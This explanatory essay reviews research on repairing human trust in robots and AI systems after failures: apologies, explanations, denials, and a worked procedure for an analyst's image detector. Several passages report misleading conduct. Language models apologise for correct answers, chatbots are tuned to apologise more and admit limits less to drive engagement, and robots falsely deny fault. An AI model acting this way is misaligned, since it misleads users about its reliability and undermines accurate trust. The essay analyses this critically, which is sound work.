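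*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In the paper's own experiment, however, trust ratings were not significantly higher when the robot named and fixed a misplaced piece or a failed grasp than when it apologized vaguely and left any fixing to the person. Trust ratings alone would therefore give a trainer little reason to have the robot fix its mistakes.

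### Errors and deliberate choices

The cause of a failure affects how much an explanation can restore trust. In the simulation by Kox and colleagues, 44 students each heard their partner blame one explosion on a weak sensor and another on a deliberate choice of the quickest route. In both explanations, the partner acknowledged having exposed the student to danger.

| Explanation | Quality rated (1 to 5) | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
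|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Trust in the partner's benevolence recovered completely after the error explanation and fell further after the choice explanation. The same people had the same time to recover in both missions, so the difference must come from what the partner said. Trust in its ability recovered by 38% in one case and 22% in the other, but this is harder to interpret because every participant heard an explanation, and some of the recovery might have happened without one.

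It is also odd that participants' ratings of their partner's ability recovered after the error explanation, which gave them a reason to trust its detection less. They had just learned that the partner's sensor couldn't detect explosives, and nobody had replaced the sensor. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting fault worked as an apology, and that some people blamed the sensor instead of the partner. But anyone about to follow that partner across the same ground depends on both the partner and its sensor.

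Telling people that a failure resulted from a deliberate choice can reduce their trust, so engineers may be tempted to call it a fault instead. If they have set an analyst's detector to accept more misses and they call the next miss an error, she will wait for a fix that isn't coming. They should explain the choice and tell her who can change it. In Kox and colleagues' study, explaining a failure as a deliberate choice made the partner less likeable but did not significantly reduce people's willingness to take it on another mission.

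### Apologies from language models

An apology from a language model can reveal little about whether the model will change its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had simulated users object to answers from 14 models, which produced 32,340 replies. The models apologised in 33% of the replies and changed their original claim in 41% of those. This was only somewhat more often than in replies without an apology, where the overall figures imply a rate of about 32%.

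Keeping the claim was often correct, because the simulated users objected to good answers as well as bad ones. But apologizing for a correct answer is also misleading, because it suggests the answer was wrong.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) found that when language models dealt with one another, an apology was weak evidence that a model would cooperate afterwards. Some models apologised and paid compensation, then returned to mutual non-cooperation. The paper recommends judging repair by what the models do next.

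Apologies may keep people engaged with a chatbot. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) studied students using ChatGPT and found that the chatbot's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement, while wrong answers and statements of its limits predicted less engagement. This is only a correlation, and students who prompt an apology by complaining about an error may be more persistent to begin with. If the pattern is causal, though, developers who want more engagement have a reason to make chatbots apologise more and admit their limits less, which is the opposite of what accurate trust requires.

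The wording of an apology also matters to people. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies to a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot had given her the wrong time for a booking, suggested careers based on her gender, or invented a citation. People generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but they preferred more empathic ones for the gender bias and had no clear preference for the invented citation.

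Every apology in that study came with a successful correction, so the choices show which wording people like after the problem is solved, but not whether trust returned. The explanation for the invented citation was that the chatbot generates text from patterns without checking it. That is a good reason to expect more invented citations, so such an explanation should probably lower trust in the chatbot's references.

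### Estimating what each message does

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, measured repair by what people did next. In each of 60 online trials set in an imaginary hospital, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it to the rooms. They then counted coloured shapes, which stood for sorting medicines. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made by itself. The researchers recruited 19 people and excluded three who didn't seem to be taking the task seriously, leaving 16.

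After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers then fitted a hidden-state model in which trust is either high or low, as in the two-state model of the analyst's trust.

| Message | Example | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | It received the wrong room information | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | It mixed up the room numbers | 0.83 | 0 |
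| Long explanation | A smudge on its cameras confused it, and staff have cleaned the lens | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology with promise | It is sorry and will make sure this doesn't happen again | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, with an 88% chance of doing so, but it had no chance of rebuilding low trust. The long explanation was best at rebuilding low trust, with a 10% chance, and had a 74% chance of preserving high trust. A denial is therefore more likely to leave trust high only if the chance that trust was high before the failure is above about 42%. If that chance is 80%, trust has a 70% chance of being high after a denial and a 61% chance after a long explanation. If it is 20%, the figures are 18% and 23%.

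Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 10. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a curve between these ratings and the estimates, on which an estimate of 0.42 corresponds to a rating of about 4.6. The apology with a promise did worse than the long explanation at every level of trust.

These probabilities are less precise than they look. Given how often people used the robot, there were probably 30 to 60 failures for each kind of message. Even if 30 of those had involved high trust, the gap between 0.88 and 0.74 would amount to about four failures.

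The study also had no condition in which the robot failed and said nothing, so it can rank the messages but can't show that any of them was better than silence. The long explanation combined a cause, news of a fix or one in progress, and sometimes an assurance that the failure wouldn't recur, so its advantage may have come from its content rather than its length. The robots' success rate stayed at 75% throughout, so the reported fixes didn't improve their performance.

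One successful delivery did more to raise trust than any message. It turned low trust into high trust with probability 0.21, about twice the probability for the long explanation. When people with low trust steered the robot themselves, their trust always stayed low, so in this model people who stop using the robot altogether never regain trust in it.

### Whether that trust was worth restoring

Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 when they steered it. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, letting it deliver alone earns 150*p* − 100 points on average, which exceeds 30 only when *p* is above about 0.87. The robot's actual success rate was 75%, so people earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery when they relied on it, 17.5 fewer than when they steered.

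The counting task doesn't justify relying on the robot. It followed every delivery and was scored the same way whoever had made the delivery: 20 points for a right answer, −20 for a wrong one and −100 for none. It would therefore change the best choice only if steering made people count much worse. To offset steering's 17.5-point advantage, their rate of right answers would have to fall by 44 percentage points after steering, or their rate of unanswered questions would have to rise by 15 percentage points. Mangalindan and colleagues don't report the counting scores, but effects that large seem unlikely.

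Some participants may have sent the robot alone to save time, since steering took effort and they received a flat $12 for about an hour. This could explain why people with low trust still did so in about half the trials. But the researchers had told them to maximise their score, and by that standard low trust served them better than high trust. On simple deliveries, moving from low to high trust raised reliance from 51% to 100% and lowered their score by an average of 8.6 points each time. The messages that best protected trust therefore did the most to keep people relying on a robot they should have steered themselves.

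Mangalindan and colleagues plan to use their model to choose a robot's messages in real time. A system optimized for high trust will make this mistake automatically, so it should be optimized for the team's score instead. They also warn designers not to use denial to deceive people or to shift blame when the robot is at fault. A truthful denial is fine, for example if someone entered the wrong room number. The 0.88 figure doesn't account for the harm of being caught in a false denial, because participants had no way to check who was to blame.

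### Keeping trust good enough for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) treat repair as only one way to manage trust. They propose "satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than an unreliable drone flying near civilians. If trust is too low, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, the machine or a teammate can lower it with a timely warning.

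The analyst could reduce the trust required by having a colleague review the detector's answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose the colleague catches enough errors to cut the average loss from a wrong answer from 40 points to 5, and the review deducts 2 points per image. Her break-even reliability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so she can use the detector again without changing her opinion of it.

This approach avoids restoring trust for its own sake, and in the delivery experiment it would have pointed towards more steering. However, trust that is good enough for people to cooperate may still be inaccurate. An analyst who thinks a detector is 90% reliable when it is only 80% reliable trusts it enough to use it unsupervised, although she should be checking its work. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for warnings in such cases, but it is an outline that nobody has tested as a whole. It also depends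 on estimating trust during the work from indirect signs, such as how closely people and robots move together, which Webb and Hunt studied with 22 participants.

The main reply is that some failures still need an explanation. Webb and Hunt quote a participant in that study whose robots had stopped responding during a simulated search: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." With more control, that person still would not have known why no robot came or whether one would come next time. People who are harmed arguably deserve an explanation even if it does not increase their trust.

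Reducing the trust required can also make undertrust permanent. If the analyst stops relying on the detector, she may stop seeing its successes, and she will keep doing work it could have done. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, agrees that the aim is not maximum trust, but notes that unnecessary monitoring slows a team and adds to its workload.

Webb and Hunt still include trust repair as an option, so the two positions are compatible. The team can require less trust immediately while the engineers investigate, then try to restore trust if the machine turns out to deserve it.

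### A procedure for the analyst's detector

Suppose the retrained detector, which is right 95% of the time overall, misses a convoy in fog, and the analyst starts to override it on all kinds of images. The procedure below is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

**1. Fixing the fault.** The engineers first need to find out whether the detector has a fault, since even one that is 95% accurate makes an average of one error in every 20 images. They should test it on 100 archived foggy images with known answers, and withhold its answers in fog until it passes. A reasonable pass mark is six errors or fewer. A detector that is 88% accurate would pass about 4% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate would pass about 77% of the time. If the detector fails and they retrain it, they should test it on images they did not use for the retraining, and follow the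 usual routine for an update.

**2. Deciding whether trust should return.** The trainer compares the detector's test accuracy with the accuracy the analyst now expects, separately for foggy and clear images. If the detector passes in fog, her expectation for foggy images should move towards the tested accuracy, whatever she believed before the miss. If it fails, her trust in it for foggy images should stay low, and only her trust in it for clear images needs repair. If she expected too much before the miss, some of the drop in trust is a correction that the trainer should not try to reverse.

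**3. Choose the message.** It should follow from what the engineers found.

| Finding | What to tell her | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that they have fixed | The cause, the fix and the test result | A promise that it will never fail again |
| A fault that they haven't fixed | When the detector fails, and what she should check | General reassurance |
| An ordinary chance error | The error rate, and how often she should expect an error | An invented cause |
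| A deliberate setting | The choice, the reason for it and who can change it | Calling it an error |
| A cause outside the detector | The evidence for that cause | Blaming anyone without evidence |

An apology can accompany any of these if the failure wasted her time or embarrassed her. It should come from the engineers, who can mean it, and shouldn't replace the information. If they have time, they should also recheck her earlier foggy images.

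To check whether trust has been repaired, the trainer asks the user how many of 100 foggy images she expects the detector to get right. The trainer then gives her foggy images with known answers and compares her choices with those answers. A good result is that she accepts most of the detector's right answers and still catches many of its wrong ones. The trainer should repeat the check after about a week of normal work, because the effect of a repair message may be brief.

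If she still underestimates a detector that has passed its test, she needs more evidence rather than another apology. The trainer can show her the detector's answers on a representative set of archived foggy images, each followed by the correct answer. If each success restored her trust with probability 0.21, as in the delivery experiment, three successes would give her about an even chance of regaining high trust and ten would give her a 91% chance. The 0.21 figure comes from people who had sent a robot out and seen it succeed, so these estimates are only a rough guide to how she would respond to archived images.

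If she instead accepts nearly all of the detector's answers in fog, including the wrong ones, the repair has made her trust it too much. The trainer should then show her the errors the detector still makes in fog and test her again.
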